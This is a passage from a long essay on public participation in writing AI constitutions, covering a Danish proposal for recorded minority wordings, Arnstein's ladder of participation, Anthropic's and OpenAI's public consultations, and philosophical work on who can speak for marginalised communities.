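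Dissenting opinions in constitutional courts work similarly, since a later majority sometimes adopts them. A written record would also help people notice when one group has captured the process, because anyone could see that the same community's wording was in the minority at review after review and ask why. By contrast, readers of Anthropic's public constitution cannot tell from its text that a majority of voters wanted AI to prioritize the needs of marginalized communities.

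The constitution would let those who train and deploy a model decide how it handles a contested provision. They could have it set out the range of reasonable positions, which alignment researchers call Overton pluralism. They could make the main wording the default and use the minority wording in the settings where it applies. Or they could have the model leave the decision to a person, which Beltoft and colleagues think is often right for high-stakes public services. Caputo argues that models need principles for balancing the values they receive, and labelling a provision as contested could support such a principle. But if the main wording is the default, the minority wording has no effect until someone enables it, even if the constitution gives the two equal standing.

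### One provision, two wordings

A Danish dispute shows how the procedure might work. Danish authorities used psychological tests of "parenting competency" in child protection cases, and critics had long said that the tests didn't reflect Greenlandic language, culture or norms. International IDEA's *Authorities revoke controversial “parenting competency” test used on Greenlanders* (2025) reports an outcry in November 2024, when authorities took a baby from a Greenlandic mother hours after birth. Two months later, the Danish and Greenlandic governments agreed to stop using the tests in cases involving Greenlanders from May 2025. Euronews (2025) cites a 2022 report that found 5.6% of children with a Greenlandic background in Denmark were in care, compared with 1% of children with a Danish background. These figures don't show how much of the gap came from the tests.

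Suppose that Denmark had already had a public model in 2023 and that municipal caseworkers used it to summarise files. An invented provision might have read:

*Report the results of recognised tests as evidence of a parent's ability.*

A Greenlandic association objects and proposes another wording:

*Say whether a test suits the parent's language and culture. If it doesn't, do not present the result as evidence of the parent's ability.*

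The association could easily show that the objection belongs to a constituency, but it would have more trouble showing that the dispute concerns values. A psychologist on the committee might reply that a study could settle whether the test works for Greenlanders, because that is a factual question. That is partly true, but the study would have to compare test scores with some standard of good parenting, and the association objects to Danes choosing that standard. The committee could refuse contested status while it waited for the study, and the model would go on reporting the scores.

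If the committee agreed with the association, the text would include both wordings. A mistake could lead to a family losing its child, so the municipality might leave the test to a caseworker and have the model summarise the rest of the file. The committee could have made the association's wording the main one at the first review after the governments' agreement in January 2025.

### What the simulation tested

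Beltoft and colleagues tested the procedure with an agent-based model, a computer simulation in which many simple actors behave according to fixed probabilities. The model had 1,000 citizens and a committee of 25 developers and 25 citizens drawn at random. The same committee sat for 100 rounds. Every proposed provision was either harmful or harmless, but the actors couldn't see which. An honest committee member judged this correctly 85% of the time, while a bad-faith member voted for a harmful provision 95% of the time. A provision needed half the votes to pass. The researchers counted a run as successful if at least 90% of the provisions in the final text were harmless.

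Their main finding is that the process remained stable when half the citizens acted in bad faith, provided that 75% of the committee acted in good faith. The 75% follows from the share of dishonest citizens and the way they set up the committee. They assumed that all 25 developers were honest. If half the citizens are dishonest, about half of the 25 citizen members will be too, which leaves 37 or 38 honest members out of 50.

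It is easy to see why such a committee holds. With b bad-faith members, the expected number of votes for a harmful provision is

0.15(50 − b) + 0.95b.

Having 12 or 13 bad-faith members yields about 17 or 18 votes, well short of the 25 needed. Reaching 25 would take 22 bad-faith members, nearly all the citizens on the committee. The developers therefore provide most of the protection. When at least three quarters of citizens acted in bad faith, a typical text was entirely harmless if developers held 75% of the seats, 58% harmless if they held half, and entirely harmful if they held a quarter or none. Beltoft and colleagues acknowledge that reserving more seats for developers takes power from citizens, but they don't test what happens when the developers act in bad faith.

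The process's reliability also depended on the form of attack. When bad actors proposed harmful provisions, the process was reliable until they made up more than 55% of citizens. At 60%, the typical text was still 98% harmless, but more than a quarter of the runs failed, probably because an unlucky draw of the committee lasted for the whole run. When bad actors instead flooded the committee with false claims of disagreement, the process was reliable up to 80%.

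Flooding is the greater danger for a minority, because genuine claims have to wait behind false ones. Averaged over all levels of bad faith, the committee granted 46% of genuine claims under this attack, compared with 83% under the other attack. Even with no bad actors, 465 items were still waiting at the end, because the committee could handle only twenty items a round and new proposals alone filled that limit.

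The simulation did not include separate communities, coordinated attacks or degrees of harm, and nobody trained a language model on the resulting text. About 17,000 Greenlanders live in Denmark, roughly 0.3% of the population. A real committee of 25 citizens chosen by lot would have only about a 7% chance of including any of them.

Leaving communities out of the simulation also hides a risk that exists even when committee members act in good faith. In the simulation, an honest member recognised a genuine disagreement 90% of the time, whoever raised it. Beltoft and colleagues set this figure higher than the one for judging harm because they think it is easier to describe a disagreement than to decide who is right. That seems true of familiar disputes, such as assisted dying, but less so when the committee lacks the concepts one side is using.

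Suppose all fifty members are honest. If each has a 90% chance of recognising a disagreement, the claim almost always succeeds, because the majority outvotes the few who miss it. If each has only a 40% chance when the claim comes from one particular community, it succeeds about one time in ten. A large committee corrects mistakes that its members make independently, but it amplifies a blind spot that most of them share.

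### Who has to explain the disagreement?

The Greenlandic association knew what was wrong with the tests and had allies. The Danish Institute for Human Rights' *Testing of parenting competencies in Greenlanders in Denmark* had examined the use of tests not adapted to Greenlandic culture. Other people would find the proposer's burden much harder to meet.

One of Goetze's examples is Wendy Sanford, an upper-class Republican who became depressed after her son was born. She and her husband blamed her for the depression until a friend took her to a feminist discussion group, where she learned about postpartum depression. If a committee had asked her before that about a rule that treated a new mother's misery as a personal failing, she might have accepted it, leaving no dissent to record. Afterwards she could have objected, but the committee might have wondered which constituency her objection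 belonged to, because the concept came from feminists and she wasn't yet one of them.

Goetze also imagines the last survivor of an Indigenous culture, whose neighbours can't understand how he thinks about hunting. He might have a good objection to a hunting rule, but no living group shares it.

The requirement that a disagreement survive informed deliberation could cause the most trouble. When committee members don't understand an objection, they may assume that the objector has misunderstood the rule. They explain it again, she repeats herself, and they conclude that she needs more information. The requirement doesn't specify whose lack of information counts. On a generous reading, the committee has to learn too, and once it does, it might adopt her view as settled text. But she carries the burden of proof, so her claim fails if the members remain confused. *Democratic Equality beyond Deliberation*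 argues more broadly that deliberation can't deliver the equality its supporters expect without fair background conditions for interpretation, since news, campaigns and entertainment influence which reasons people find convincing.

Even a group with clear concepts and strong institutions can be ignored. In *Epistemic Justice and Decolonial Intersectional Futures in Deliberative Democracy*, Slaviero (2025) studied the consultation on Norway's 2023 Education Act. The Sámi Parliament, which represents the Indigenous Sámi people, proposed concrete measures to ensure that Sámi children learned their languages and cultures. The education ministry included none of these proposals in its public hearings, and nobody consulted Sámi representatives about who should sit on the committee that drafted the bill. The Sámi Parliament withheld its consent. Slaviero used documents and interviews with the Sámi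 Parliament's staff, so the ministry might explain its reasons differently. Still, the Sámi Parliament would have had little trouble meeting Beltoft and colleagues' three criteria. The Danish procedure could have put the Sámi Parliament's wording beside the ministry's, but only if the people running the process had granted contested status.

### Review and recorded authorship

Beltoft and colleagues have some answers to this problem. They expect every version of the constitution to have flaws, and regular revision gives people time to find better words. Carmita Wood's group might have failed with its first claim and succeeded with a later one. However, the scheduled reviews cover only provisions that already have contested status, so a group whose claim the committee refused would have to start again with the same burden of proof. In the simulation, a fifth of newly settled provisions also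 became "core", after which nobody could contest them. Beltoft and colleagues say a real process might still let people review core provisions, at least for their phrasing.

Recording authorship also helps readers see whose views a draft reflects. The first Danish draft might draw on a survey of 300,000 Danes' values, human rights law, and the professional ethics of fields like social work. Listing these sources would show readers that much of the draft uses the majority's vocabulary, and a Greenlander could point out who had no part in writing it.

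But the record can fail to show the most serious exclusion. If the committee refuses all of a community's claims, the text will contain no minority wordings from that community, just as if the community were content. Publishing every refused claim in the claimant's own words, with the committee's reasons, would distinguish the two cases without requiring the model to act on the claims.

The rule about drafting is also questionable. Beltoft and colleagues want the body that writes the main wording to write the minority wording too, since a separate body might write it less well and so quietly weaken the dissent. The worry is sensible, but a committee may write a polished version of a view it hasn't understood. STELA's researchers listened carefully to what a participant said about state services for Black schools, yet the point seems to be missing from their rules. In constitutional courts,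 which Beltoft and colleagues cite as a precedent, dissenting judges normally write their own opinions. A community could likewise write its own dissent, with help from the committee's drafters.

### Which political community?

In *Public Constitutional AI*, the legal scholar Gilad Abiri (2024) makes a fuller case for giving a country its own AI constitution. He is concerned with legitimacy, meaning a widespread belief that those in power exercise it rightfully. A company can train a well-behaved model and still lack legitimacy, because no political community wrote the rules. Abiri argues that when Anthropic writes principles for all of humanity, it asks people to trust it with political choices they had no part in making.

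Abiri proposes that each country write a constitution and require every powerful model used there, public or private, to be trained on it. The government would first teach people about AI and collect their proposals. Experts and representatives would then draft the text in private, and the public would ratify it, perhaps in a referendum. An AI court would hear complaints about models, and developers would use its rulings as examples when training new models. He calls this a thought experiment and assumes that training a model on a constitution works as its developers say.

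A constitution for a Danish public model would have the national institutions that Abiri asks for. But he also relies on a community's "shared common sense", which lets its members judge one another's claims. This common sense is close to Fricker's collective stock of concepts and can have the same gaps. Danes could debate and ratify a constitution that most of them recognised as their own, and it might still leave out what Greenlandic parents knew about the tests. If it were drafted in private, the public might also never learn that anyone had raised the matter.

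Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, adds that rules should use a stable vocabulary so that people can learn them. This would help most users, though it could make it harder to add new concepts. He balances it with a right to petition for changes, which officials would have to answer, and with impartial review of decisions. Beltoft and colleagues' procedure could use both petitions and reviews for claims that the committee refuses.

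The AI court might help people who don't yet have a name for their experience. A mother could describe what the model did in her case without first proving that a constituency disagrees about a value. Several similar cases might reveal a pattern, like the one the women in Wood's group found by comparing their stories. The court would still have to find that the model had broken a principle, and her complaint might not fit any principle, just as Wood's didn't fit any accepted category. But a published ruling would at least record her account for the next person with the same problem.

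Greenlanders also had their own government to argue against the tests. Its minister for children, Peter P. Olsen, told reporters that ending them had been "a long-term process". Abiri's argument that rules need a real political community behind them applies to minority wordings too. Denmark could let bodies like the Greenlandic government enter a dissent without asking the committee for contested status.

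## How much power participants had, and the charge of tokenism

Wording from a minority in a national AI constitution does little for that minority if every agency that uses the model can ignore it. Poor residents of American cities had a similar problem in the 1960s, when federal programmes required officials to involve them in rebuilding their neighbourhoods. In *A Ladder of Citizen Participation*, Arnstein (1969) sorted these efforts by how much power the residents got. She had advised the government on participation in one of the programmes, Model Cities, and she judged much of the participation to be tokenism, or consulting people with no obligation to act on what they say.

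### Eight rungs

Arnstein's ladder runs from no power at the bottom to full power at the top:

1. Manipulation: officials put residents on powerless committees to win their support.
2. Therapy: officials treat the residents' attitudes as the problem and try to cure them.
3. Informing: officials tell residents what will happen and don't negotiate.
4. Consultation: officials ask for opinions but promise nothing.
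5. Placation: residents advise and have some influence, but officials decide.
6. Partnership: both sides share decisions under rules that neither can change alone.
7. Delegated power: residents hold most of the votes on a particular plan.
8. Citizen control: residents run the programme themselves.

She counts the bottom two as non-participation, the next three as tokenism and the top three as citizen power.

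Arnstein's examples of consultation resemble some of the AI projects. At a meeting in New Haven, officials asked for a show of hands on whether people wanted a health clinic, which an observer compared to asking who favours motherhood. Some of the vaguer principles in Anthropic's public constitution won support just as easily. She also describes surveys in which poor mothers ranked playgrounds for small children first. Most didn't know what else they could have asked for, and she suspects that they would have ranked free health insurance higher if they had known. STELA's participants likewise could only ask for improvements to conversations that somebody else had chosen.

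Philadelphia reached partnership. The city wrote an application of more than 400 pages for a Model Cities grant and asked community leaders to endorse it at a hastily called meeting. The leaders threatened to protest, got a couple of weeks to read the application, and rewrote its section on participation. Their version, which the city submitted word for word, gave the residents' organisation five of the eleven seats on the policy committee and the right to review every plan before the city council saw it. The organisation also received more than $20,000 a month, partly to pay its own planners.

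Arnstein reports that only about fifteen of the first 75 Model Cities shared power with residents to a significant degree, and in all but one of those, residents had forced the city to do so with angry demands.

### The charge against machine learning

Mona Sloane and three colleagues made a similar charge against AI developers in *Participation Is Not a Design Fix for Machine Learning*, first posted in 2020. They warned of "participation-washing", in which a company involves people to make a system look fair. They described three kinds of participation. The first is work such as labeling data, which machine learning already depends on heavily and which people often do without credit. The second is consultation, which is usually brief and on the designer's terms. They preferred the third, in which designers and communities build lasting relationships and share decisions.

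Later research supports the complaint. *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development* (Kallina, Bohné and Singh, 2025) summarises a review by Fernando Delgado and colleagues of 80 research articles about software that researchers developed with outside participants. In most of the projects, participants had no power over the main objectives. Lara Groves and colleagues interviewed people in the AI industry who favoured public participation. The interviewees knew what good practice looked like but could rarely name an example from their own workplace, and they blamed the time and money that participation requires.

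Kallina and colleagues compared official advice with what developers do. They read 56 guidance documents from 29 organisations outside the private sector and found that 26 of the organisations recommended participation as a way to rebalance decision-making power. They also surveyed 130 people who develop AI commercially and interviewed ten of them. Respondents mostly involved others to understand their needs (58%) or concerns (52%), or to make a product easier to use (48%). Only 11% did so to give agency to the people a system affects.

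Of the 130 respondents, 28% thought their system affected the general public, but only 4% of all respondents had involved any members of the public. Kallina and colleagues found no significant link between whether a system affected a group and whether developers involved that group, but that test is weak because only about five respondents had involved the public. Even if all five worked on systems that affect the public, about 31 of the roughly 36 respondents with such systems had not involved any members of the public.

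None of the ten interviewees described deciding a system's purpose with the people who would use it or be affected by it. Management usually set the purpose, and outsiders tested a prototype later. One interviewee had warned managers about a serious risk to a vulnerable group and found that they would "do a bit" if bad press threatened the numbers.

The survey covered AI products in general, and most respondents came from an online research panel, so it doesn't describe the few companies that train the leading language models. Its invitation mentioned stakeholder involvement, which probably attracted people who cared about it more than most, so practice elsewhere may be worse.

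### Where the cases stand

The rungs in this table are judgements, and some are close calls. The Danish entry describes a proposal that nobody has carried out.

| Case | Who set the agenda | Who wrote the final text | Who could veto it | Who could change it later | Rung |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uli's guideline | Project team | Project team, revised after activists disagreed | Project team | Project team | Placation |
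| STELA | Researchers | Researchers | Researchers | Researchers | Consultation |
| Collective Constitutional AI | Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project | Participants, with edits by researchers | Opinion groups could block statements; Anthropic could shelve the whole | Anthropic | Placation |
| Community Models | Each community | Members, using software | Members | Members | Citizen control of the text only |
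| Samiksha | Researchers, advised by local organisations | Researchers | Researchers | Researchers | Consultation |
| CALMA | Researchers chose the setting, participants the topics | Participants | Participants | Nobody, since the pilot ended | Consultation |
| Te Hiku Media | Te Hiku and its elders | Te Hiku's language specialists | The specialists | Te Hiku | Citizen control |
| Danish proposal | Anyone taking part | Joint committee | Joint committee | Joint committee | Partnership |

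Uli ranks above STELA because the activists' disagreements changed the guideline while the activists were still using it. Collective Constitutional AI is the hardest to place because participants did more than advise, since their votes settled most of the text, but Anthropic alone decided what to do with the finished model. CALMA's participants wrote their own axes, but nobody had agreed to use them.

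Under Arnstein's definition, residents have citizen control when they can run a programme, take charge of its policy and negotiate the terms on which outsiders may change it. They don't need absolute power, which she says nobody has. Te Hiku meets that standard for its speech model. The Community Models groups meet it for their documents, but not for the model that uses them.

### What Anthropic did with public input

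Anthropic adopted a new principle on respect for disability rights from its 2023 experiment, Collective Constitutional AI, according to its 2024 model card for Claude 3. In January 2026 the company replaced the list of principles that included it.

It is much harder to trace anything from the public constitution into the new one. Anthropic lists five people, several Claude models and "many other contributors" as the authors, and thanks colleagues and external reviewers. Willison (2026) counted fifteen named outsiders who had helped to review the text, two of them Catholic clergy. The thousand Americans who voted in 2023 don't appear in the opening credits. The new document shares their concern for impartiality, but a company could easily have arrived at that without them. A participant would have no simple way to find out whether her vote still had any influence.

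The document describes itself as the "final authority" on Anthropic's vision for Claude. Anthropic has given up its copyright in the text, so any community may rewrite it for its own model. But only Anthropic can change the version used to train Claude.

Anthropic also published a study in March 2026 in which nearly 81,000 of its users described what they hoped for and feared from AI. They came from 159 countries, and many wanted more time for life outside work, according to Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026). The team behind the study says on its *Societal Impacts* page that it turns its findings into changes to Claude's behaviour. On Arnstein's ladder this is consultation, because the respondents had no say in which findings the company would act on. The study also included only people who already used Claude.

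### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI's equivalent of a constitution is the Model Spec, a public document that describes how its models should behave. The company ran small pilot studies before updating the Model Spec in February 2025, and a fuller consultation that summer. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reports that about a thousand people in 19 countries each reviewed between five and twenty prompts on which reasonable people might disagree. They ranked four answers to each prompt and explained their choices. They didn't read or comment on the Model Spec itself.

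OpenAI had a model rank the same answers according to the Model Spec, and people agreed with its rankings about 80% of the time. The company admits that the model's earlier training on human preferences probably influenced its rankings, so the figure doesn't measure support for the Model Spec alone.

Where the model's rankings differed from people's, OpenAI drafted changes in two ways. In one, a reasoning model looked for patterns, proposed new wording and tested whether it brought the rankings closer together. In the other, a researcher read the participants' explanations and proposed changes, which took longer but caught things the automated method missed. In one conversation, for instance, only the researcher noticed that participants would want the chatbot to pick up on an indirect hint of suicide.

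OpenAI staff then weighed the proposals against safety policy, product plans and risks that the participants hadn't considered. The company adopted some, postponed others and rejected the rest. LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) reports that OpenAI revised its guidance on political content for a broad audience. It did not adopt proposals on political content tailored to particular audiences or on erotica for adults.

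OpenAI had a good reason to be cautious about tailored political content. Someone judging a single persuasive letter may see nothing wrong with it, but a company has to consider what happens when a campaign orders a million of them. However, OpenAI acknowledges that it didn't take its final proposals back to the participants, so they couldn't answer this objection or suggest a narrower rule.

OpenAI's consultation looked for preferences that the whole crowd shared, which put concepts held by only one community at a disadvantage, as group-aware consensus does. The company says it wants to study disagreement among participants and might one day offer several sets of defaults.

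OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) states that many changes to the Spec since its first version came from public feedback. Any OpenAI employee can propose a change, and staff from across the company approve the final text. The public can comment but has no vote.

### Replies to the charge

Consultation can supply a missing concept even when it transfers no power, as an example in Arnstein's article shows. Planners in Denver assumed that poor residents needed lessons in how to shop because local shopkeepers overcharged them. The residents explained that the same shopkeepers gave them credit and advice, and were often the only people nearby who would cash a welfare cheque. The planners dropped the lessons and agreed to set up credit institutions. This was full uptake, because the planners replaced their own understanding of the shops with the residents'.

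Participants who have power may still not produce new ideas. Arnstein quotes an evaluation of Model Cities programmes in which residents were directly responsible for drawing up plans. They had too little time and too little independent technical help, and they mostly came up with very traditional solutions. A community given one weekend to write a chatbot's constitution may well settle for familiar values such as helpfulness and respect.

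The ladder therefore measures neither epistemic repair nor the importance of what people control. People in the Second Life Project had far more power over their constitution than OpenAI's participants had over the Model Spec. But hardly anyone used Second Life's chatbot, while changing a few sentences in the Model Spec can affect answers to millions of people. Power still matters when officials won't listen, because the Denver residents would have had no remedy if the planners had insisted on the lessons.

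A second reply is that if one community had full control of a model everyone uses, every other community would have none. Arnstein cites critics of neighbourhood control who made related arguments, saying it would split up public services, cost more, and let opportunists within a minority exploit their neighbours. She took these arguments seriously but answered that the residents had already tried everything else.

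This reply works as an argument against citizen control of a general chatbot's whole constitution, but it is less convincing against partnership, or against a veto over a narrow matter that mainly affects one group. For example, Māori speakers could decide whether a model's Māori is good enough to release without also deciding how it discusses tax. A rule about abuse aimed at Dalit women is a harder case because it also restricts what other people may say, which gives them some claim to take part in the decision.

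Developers can also reply that they never promised more. Bergman and colleagues wrote that STELA was not fully participatory, Anthropic called its public constitution an experiment, and OpenAI published a list of its study's limitations. Some of Arnstein's worst examples depend on deceit, and nothing like that happened in the AI projects. In one example, officials collected signatures for a new neighbourhood health and welfare centre without mentioning that it would only refer people to existing agencies across town.

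Openness is a good defence against accusations of participation-washing. But Arnstein defined tokenism by the lack of power, and a company that admits it may ignore participants can still do so. Openness helps more when it covers the results too. OpenAI announced which proposals it had rejected, so outsiders could dispute its reasons. STELA's second review, by contrast, gave no example of a rule that had caused a conflict.

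### Making participation binding

Some researchers want communities to have power that doesn't depend on a developer's goodwill. Mushkani, Berard and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, propose a "Right to AI", a right to help shape and govern the AI systems that affect one's life. They adapt Arnstein's ladder into four tiers. At the first and lowest, people are consumers who can perhaps fill in a feedback form. At the second, companies take some public input but keep control. At the third, governments set the rules. At the fourth, citizens set them through, for example, assemblies and jointly owned data.

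Mushkani and colleagues rank government control above company control in the middle tiers of their scheme, though they acknowledge that governments may overlook local knowledge. This order is questionable for marginalized communities. A government can enforce standards on everyone, but parolees would not gain power if control of their chatbot passed from a company to the parole office. The Norwegian ministry that left out the Sámi Parliament's proposals was also a public body.

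They recommend local AI councils that begin as advisers and may gain authority over time. Arnstein's evidence suggests that such bodies seldom gain authority unless the community has some leverage. Philadelphia's residents could threaten to oppose a federal grant that the city badly wanted. Te Hiku can withhold recordings that companies want, but most communities have nothing comparable.

A paid community body would have leverage from the start if it had authority over deployment thresholds, the standards a model must meet before a developer may release it. Suppose a panel of Kannada speakers could require an average score of 2.5 out of 3 for local and cultural knowledge on Samiksha before any company launched a health chatbot in Kannada. The panel would have delegated power, because the company would have to meet the threshold or persuade the panel to lower it.

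The panel would need to score each small community separately, because a threshold for the whole population would not protect these communities. Bao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge*, warn that an answer acceptable to most people can consistently fail a minority, and that averages hide this. A Danish model that failed every Greenlander in Denmark could still satisfy 99.7% of the population.

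Ordinary tests can also miss the failures that matter most. Bao and colleagues gave four models 91 prompts that involved conflicting aims, legitimate disagreement or missing information. Only 13.7% of the answers dealt properly with the difficulty, or 27.2% if partial successes count. Some of the others looked cautious or factually precise but had flaws such as presenting a mainstream view as undisputed. The prompts were synthetic and the study was a demonstration, so the percentages are weak evidence about everyday use. The results still suggest that a panel should write some of its own tests.

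Another weakness of a veto over release is that a developer that found the Kannada threshold too expensive could choose not to offer the chatbot in Kannada. Speakers would then lose a service that might have been imperfect but useful. A veto works better against a hospital or a court, which has to serve everyone and can't leave out a language because its speakers are demanding.

A panel paid by a developer may hesitate to block that developer's product. Arnstein thought partnerships worked best when a citizens' group could pay its own leaders and hire and fire its own lawyers and technicians. To do this, an AI panel would probably need funds from a regulator or a levy on the industry. It would also need access to unreleased models, which companies guard closely.

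Legislation could provide some of this. Kallina and colleagues suggest a compulsory impact assessment at the start of development, in which a company would report how affected communities had helped decide a system's purpose. Their survey gives some reason to think companies would take notice. Only 28% of respondents involved people to meet legal requirements, but those who did ranked this, on average, as their second most important reason. Still, a company could describe a token consultation in its report and carry on. Philadelphia's residents had more power, because no plan could go to the council until the city had negotiated their objections with them.

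Frazier (2026), in *A New Research Agenda for AI Constitutionalism*, asks what would give any process the right to bind a private developer. He and a group of other scholars and practitioners are still collecting questions on the subject and don't claim to have an answer. For public services, a contract is a fairly simple answer. A parole office or a health ministry that buys a model can make a community panel's approval a condition of the purchase, and the developer can accept the condition or lose the sale. The buyer would first have to want the panel's approval, and the contract would not cover the chatbots people use at home.

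## Who can speak for a community

A panel of Kannada speakers that could block a health chatbot would have real power, but it would still be a handful of people deciding for tens of millions. They might also be unlike most Kannada speakers, since nearly everyone who wrote questions for Samiksha's pilot was a university-educated chatbot user. Giving the panel more power wouldn't make it more accurate for a developer to report its votes as what Kannada speakers want.

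### Proxies and portraits

In *Can the Subaltern Speak?*, the literary theorist Gayatri Spivak (1988) separates two meanings of "represent" that German expresses with different verbs. *Vertreten* means to act for someone, as a proxy does, and *darstellen* means to depict someone, as a portrait does. A member of parliament can be a good proxy for voters she doesn't resemble, and a voter doesn't gain the authority to act for others just by being typical of them.

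AI consultations often use the same people to make decisions for a community and to show what it thinks. A participant who votes on a rule acts as her community's proxy, though usually nobody elected her. When researchers report her vote as her community's view, they also treat her views as typical of the community. The Sámi Parliament is a proxy in the full sense because Sámi voters elect its members.

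Spivak is concerned with the "subaltern", a term she takes from the Italian Marxist Antonio Gramsci. She uses it for people cut off from the institutions through which others might hear them. Her argument has four main steps:

1. Colonial officials and local elites kept the records, and they wrote down what served their own purposes.
2. The colonised people whom outsiders can reach most easily tend to belong to an elite.
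3. The people furthest from institutions differ so much from one another that none of them can stand for the rest.
4. Intellectuals who claim that the oppressed already speak for themselves hide their own part in choosing and interpreting the speakers. She accuses the French philosophers Michel Foucault and Gilles Deleuze of this.

Gayatri Spivak concluded that the subaltern cannot speak. Her main example is Bhubaneswari Bhaduri, a young woman who killed herself in Calcutta in 1926. Bhaduri belonged to a group fighting for Indian independence and had been unable to carry out an assassination. She knew that people would suspect an illicit pregnancy, so she waited until she was menstruating. Nearly a decade later, a letter she had left for her sister revealed her political work. Spivak later asked another scholar about the story, and the scholar spoke to Bhaduri's nieces and reported that it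 had been a case of illicit love.

One family's story can't prove that nobody at the bottom of a society is ever understood. Bhaduri was also middle class, as Spivak (1999) acknowledges in *A Critique of Postcolonial Reason*, where she calls her famous conclusion "an inadvisable remark". The critic Abena Busia had pointed out that Bhaduri had spoken in some way, since Spivak could read her message. Spivak agrees, but warns against confusing a scholar's reading many years later with the subaltern speaking. The example still shows that a written explanation may fail to displace the story listeners already believe.

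In her 1999 book, Spivak writes that a line of communication between subaltern groups and institutions is "absolutely to be desired", and she doesn't want intellectuals to stop representing people. But she adds that belonging to an ethnic minority doesn't in itself make someone subaltern. An AI project that recruits members of a minority online may learn a great deal from them without reaching the people Spivak was writing about.

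### Speaking as a woman, or as a Latina

Fricker's account of testimonial injustice concerns people whom listeners believe too little. In *Typecasts, Tokens, and Spokespersons*, Emmalon Davis (2016) argues that giving someone too much credibility because of a stereotype can also wrong her. In one of her examples, a man in a shop asks a fellow customer where to find dryer sheets. When she says she doesn't work there, he replies that he knows, but that he asked her because she is a woman.

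A student reported a more serious example to Davis. A university seminar was discussing an article about Black men, and the only person of colour in the room was a Black woman. When the conversation lulled, the professor asked her what her experience with this would be.

Davis argues that when the professor assumes the student's appearance shows what she knows, she becomes interchangeable with other Black people, in this case even with men. The class then values her contribution only if she supplies the group's view, a condition Davis calls compulsory representation. Anyone else who fitted the description would have done as well, so the class has included her as a Black student but not really as an individual. The class may also conclude that Black people share a single experience.

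Someone given too much credibility on one subject is often given too little on others. Davis quotes a Latina professor whose colleagues singled her out to make statements about Latinos and otherwise ignored her research.

Philosophers disagree about whether giving someone too much credibility can be testimonial injustice. Fricker's rule is that the injustice requires too little credibility, and Luzzi lists Davis's case among several alleged counterexamples. Davis accepts that being believed too little is probably worse, and she doesn't want listeners to discount what marginalised people say. She would rather change the setting, because someone who is the only member of her group in a room is especially likely to become the group's spokesperson.

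Focus groups drawn from one community, like STELA's, partly avoid the risk of treating one person as the voice of the community, because participants can disagree. The risk returns when a researcher reports one participant's remark as the community's position. It would help to ask a Latina participant what she would want from the chatbot, rather than what Latinos want, and to let her say that she doesn't know.

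### Whoever is already in the room

In *Being-in-the-Room Privilege*, the philosopher Olúfẹ́mi Táíwò recalls a journalist offering to hand him a story because she had no idea what it was like to be Black. Táíwò is Black, but the story was about poor, segregated neighbourhoods, and he hadn't grown up in one. His parents had entered the United States under an immigration law that favoured skilled workers, and their advantages helped him into advanced classes and eventually a professorship. He writes that if he had grown up in such a neighbourhood, he and the journalist probably wouldn't have been on the phone together.

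Táíwò argues more generally that people usually need some earlier advantage to enter a room where decisions are made, such as a newsroom or a conference. The members of a marginalised group who get in therefore tend to differ from those who don't, often in ways that matter to the discussion. If everyone else in the room defers to them, authority passes to the better-off part of the group. He calls the result elite capture, meaning that a group's most advantaged people control its political agenda and resources.

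Suppose that 10% of a community went to university and that a project is ten times as likely to recruit any given graduate as any given non-graduate. Graduates will then make up about 53% of its panel. If 80% of graduates and 30% of non-graduates favour a certain rule, about 56% of the panel will favour it, although only 35% of the community does. A larger panel recruited in the same way would be just as misleading.

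Táíwò concedes that deference is often an improvement, because the person being deferred to may well know more than anyone else in the room. He objects that deference doesn't address who gets into the room. He doesn't try to measure how often elites and the rest of their group want different things, and on many questions they may agree.

Replacing the graduates with the people who have suffered most would not be enough either. "Oppression is not a prep school", Táíwò writes, and pain can destroy understanding as easily as build it. He cites the philosopher Briana Toole, who holds that social position only gives people the chance to know something. They still have to work it out, usually with others, as Carmita Wood's group did.

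Táíwò's alternative is to build new rooms, and his example is Flint, Michigan. After the city changed its water source in 2014, residents noticed that their tap water was discoloured and smelled foul. The state's environmental department insisted that the water was safe. Residents recruited scientists with laboratories, gave test kits to their neighbours and proved the department wrong. Táíwò writes that they needed the lead out of their water, not someone to celebrate their perspective. By the time he wrote, the campaign had won a $600 million settlement, and pipe replacement was nearly finished.

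### The trouble with an accurate portrait

AI researchers who find that a model misrepresents a group usually try to make it more accurate. They collect data on what the group's members believe or prefer, train the model to reproduce those views, and measure how closely its answers match them. Some have a language model play a member of a culture and rate how well other answers represent that culture, which makes the model a kind of spokesperson for it.

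Engelmann and Susser (2026) criticise this approach in *From Fair Representation to Just Recognition in Generative AI*. They accept that false portrayals can do serious harm. But a portrayal can be accurate only if there is something fixed to compare it with, and they doubt that most social groups are fixed in this way. People migrate, marry outside their group, belong to several groups and argue about what their customs mean. They cite the political theorist Seyla Benhabib, who compares a culture to a conversation that many people carry on across generations.

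Developers must also decide how to handle the disagreement when they turn it into data. Engelmann and Susser list four options: average it, weight it, partition it, or preserve it through several models or outputs. In an invented example, ten members of a community rate a nickname for their group from 1 (insulting) to 5 (affectionate). Six older members give it 1, and four younger members give it 5. Averaging produces 2.6, a rating nobody gave, while partitioning by age keeps both ratings.

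- The average is 2.6, which suggests mild dislike, although nobody holds that view.
- If the developer counts each younger member twice, because young people use the chatbot more, the average rises to 3.3, and mild dislike becomes mild approval.
- Separate models for older and younger users would fit these ten people, but would misjudge a young woman who hates the nickname.
- A single model could explain that members disagree, but the developer would have to decide which disagreements were worth mentioning.

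None of these options is simply the accurate one. Ordinary training from human feedback combines the ratings into a single reward signal, so the developer may choose the first option without noticing there was a choice. The Danish proposal to print minority wordings beside the main one falls under the fourth option.

Somebody also needs the authority to decide which portrayal is right. Participation helps, and Engelmann and Susser value it partly because it exposes political choices that an accuracy score hides. But the institution running the project often still makes the final decision.

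Engelmann and Susser's remaining objection would apply even if everyone agreed on the facts. When Safiya Noble studied image searches in the early 2010s, "doctors" returned mostly men and "nurses" mostly women. The results roughly matched the American workforce, but they reinforced the idea that the better-paid, more respected job belonged to men. Engelmann and Susser see a case for showing more women among the doctors. They admit there are reasonable arguments against it, and that a developer would have to weigh the benefit against users' need for reliable results.

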